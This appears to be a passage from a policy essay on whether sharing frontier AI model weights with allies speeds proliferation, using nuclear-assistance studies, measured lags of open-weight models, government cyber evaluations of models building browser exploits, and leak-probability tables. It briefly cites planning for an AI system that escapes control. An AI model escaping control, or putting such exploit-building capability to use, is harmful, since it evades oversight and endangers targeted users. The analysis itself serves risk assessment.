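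Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) examined a much narrower kind of help, which he called sensitive assistance: help designing or building a weapon, supplies of weapons-grade material, and help with plants that could make such material. Recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Kroenig found no such effect for ordinary civilian help, and he and Fuhrmann debated this in print in 2010.

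Both results have a selection problem. A government that already wants a bomb will look for nuclear help, so the help may partly result from its ambitions. Only about ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so a few cases can change a statistical result. Mark Bell tested many proposed causes of proliferation in 2016 and found that most added little to predictions of cases outside the data used to fit the models. Alexander Montgomery has argued that foreign help sometimes slowed programmes because recipients struggled to absorb it.

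Montgomery's objection applies less to weights, because a partner can run them without understanding how the supplier made them. Kroenig's distinction is more useful, since a copy of the weights resembles sensitive assistance, while hosted access more closely resembles civilian help. But the studies measured whether recipients acquired nuclear weapons, and a forecast of sharing requires an estimate of how many months a third country gained.

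Kroenig also found that suppliers tended to give sensitive help to countries that shared an enemy with them. A partner that broke with Washington would share an enemy with Washington's rivals, so its earlier loyalty may be a poor predictor of what it would do with its copy of the weights.

### How long a copy stays ahead

The lag L depends on which unfriendly state the forecast is about. China has strong AI companies of its own, but Russia and Iran mostly have to wait for someone to publish a comparable model. For them, the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a good estimate of L.

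*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures this lag on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. An open-weight model's lag is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because a month had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

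Other general measurements show similar lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI estimated four months for the first part of 2026. The small differences probably come from the choice of tests and the timing of releases.

The lag is longer for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated network attacks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index and found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

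The table applies the formula for the average head start to ten partners. The two-year row is for a capability that no developer is willing to publish.

| Lag before others catch up | Chance of a break in time (2% a year) | Average head start | Chance with theft (5% a year) | Average head start with theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 2 days | 12% | 5 days |
| 6.5 months | 10% | 10 days | 24% | 25 days |
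| 9 months | 14% | 20 days | 31% | 45 days |
| 2 years | 33% | 128 days | 63% | 269 days |

These figures assume that partners get the weights on the day the model becomes public. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached air-gapped customers about five months after cloud customers. If a frontier model took as long to reach partners, only about six weeks of a 6.5-month lag would remain, and the average head start without theft would fall to half a day. The partner's copy would be behind the best open-weight models in general ability when it arrived.

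These measurements may also understate the lead, because Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A supplier that shared a model with an ally before its public release would give away that longer lead.

### Kimi K3 against the closed models

A lag in months also hides how much the leading models can do that the followers can't. The best evidence of this is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which UK AISI wrote with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

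One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. The model has to crash the program, then read and write memory it shouldn't be able to reach, and finally run code of its choice. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which scored 24 per cent. The top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

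K3 never managed the last step, which lets an attacker take over someone's browser rather than just crash it. Someone who obtained a leading closed model's weights in July 2026 would therefore have gained substantial capabilities that K3 lacked.

K3 was closer to the closed models on the simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, it got six steps further than GLM-5.2. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result is limited evidence of how K3 would perform against well-protected targets. UK AISI and CAISI also warn that their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench and is less certain than their estimates for other models.

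The gap in exploit-building closed quickly. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, about five months after Anthropic announced the first model that could. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, but Barry's estimate of the lag is only slightly longer.

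Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This doesn't seem to have worked very well. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model had matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI concluded that the lag, about five months, had broadly held. If cutting hacking data did work, open-weight models would lag further in dangerous skills than in general ability, and a full copy from an ally would stay valuable for longer.

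### What an old copy can still do

A copied model loses its advantage over other models within months but keeps its abilities, and Epoch AI's work on Firefox shows how much harm a model behind the frontier can do. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in the browser, the corrected code is public for a while before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks required only one click from the victim. Better closed models existed, but that didn't protect users who hadn't yet received the update.

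How long the danger lasts depends on the target. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run hacking campaigns known by August 2026 relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and missing updates. Owners can fix these, so an old copy of a model gradually has fewer easy targets. Advice on making a biological weapon would stay dangerous for much longer, because software updates can't protect people against disease.

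Once anyone can download an equally capable model, a former partner's copy adds little to the total danger. The main risk of sharing is losing the months before then, which AISI describes as preparation time for defenders. Anthropic used such a period to let selected organisations use its most advanced model to search for flaws, and Fasano and colleagues say those organisations found more than 10,000. If defenders had planned on six months and a partner leaked the model after two, the defenders would lose four months of preparation.

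### Chips, faster progress and refused allies

The unfriendly state's head start begins when it can use the model, which may be some time after it gets the file. The delay would be short for hacking, which needs only one or two servers. Using the model across a whole economy takes many thousands of chips, and a state without them might still be waiting when others catch up. A shortage of chips also matters less over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier models from a year earlier or less.

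Faster progress has mixed effects on the value of a leaked copy. AISI says that two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. If the frontier moves faster while rivals stay the same number of months behind, each month of that gap gives someone with a leaked copy a larger advantage. But the copy also becomes outdated sooner, so the former partner has less time to use that advantage.

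The formula could fail badly if models do much of the work of AI research. A rival could then use a leaked copy to build its own next model sooner, and it would still benefit after a model equal to the original came out. A small state with a few servers couldn't do this, but China might, so onward transfer to China is more serious than the table suggests.

Refusing to share has risks too, because refused allies may build and publish their own models, and a published model reaches every unfriendly state at once. If publication cut the lag from nine months to six, every unfriendly state would gain about 91 days, compared with the average of 20 days that sharing gives away. Sharing would then be better if a refusal raised the chance of such a release by more than about 22 percentage points. With theft included, the threshold is about 50 percentage points.

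The chance is probably well below either figure at present. An ally's model would shorten the lag only if it were better than the best Chinese open-weight model. Even Amazon, which has far more money and chips than most allied governments, published a model about three months behind the best Chinese one. If China stopped publishing its best models, a good allied model would matter much more.

The calculation also leaves out hosted access, which would give most of the benefit to an ally that was refused the weights, without creating a copy that could leak. The case for sharing weights depends on how much the ally needs a model that nobody else can switch off.

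### How published forecasts treat theft and allies

The best-known scenario of this kind is "AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, China steals the weights of an advanced American model, Agent-2, in February 2027. Chinese operatives use an insider's access to copy the weights in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. The theft speeds up Chinese AI research, but China still has fewer chips than the United States and stays somewhat behind.

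Allies play little part in the scenario. The fictional company that builds Agent-2 had promised to share its models with Britain's AISI, but it interprets the promise as covering only models it releases to outside users, so the British government doesn't know what the company has. No ally receives the weights, so none can leak them or defect with them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) expects China to try to steal both weights and research secrets, and proposes that the United States develop advanced AI in a coalition with other democracies. It doesn't estimate how much the coalition would add to the risk of a leak. Wasil and colleagues planned for three emergencies, none of which begins with an ally handing over its copy of the weights: an AI system that escapes control, a foreign actor that steals weights, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards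 to make biological weapons.

It was reasonable to leave allies out of forecasts while no ally held a frontier model, and none is publicly known to hold an unrestricted copy now. Forecasters could include allies by adding nh to the yearly rate of theft from the supplier. How much this changes the forecast depends on the supplier's security. If China would steal the model from an American data centre within weeks, as "AI 2027" more or less assumes, sharing makes little difference to when China gets it. If the supplier's security is excellent, the partners become the main risk.

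The lags that Epoch AI, AISI and Raschka measure can also be read as forecasts of proliferation, since they suggest when a capability will become available to everyone. But they cover only models that a developer has published. If one government secretly gave another a copy of a model's weights, the measured lag would stay the same, and the first public sign might be an attack that no open-weight model could have carried out.
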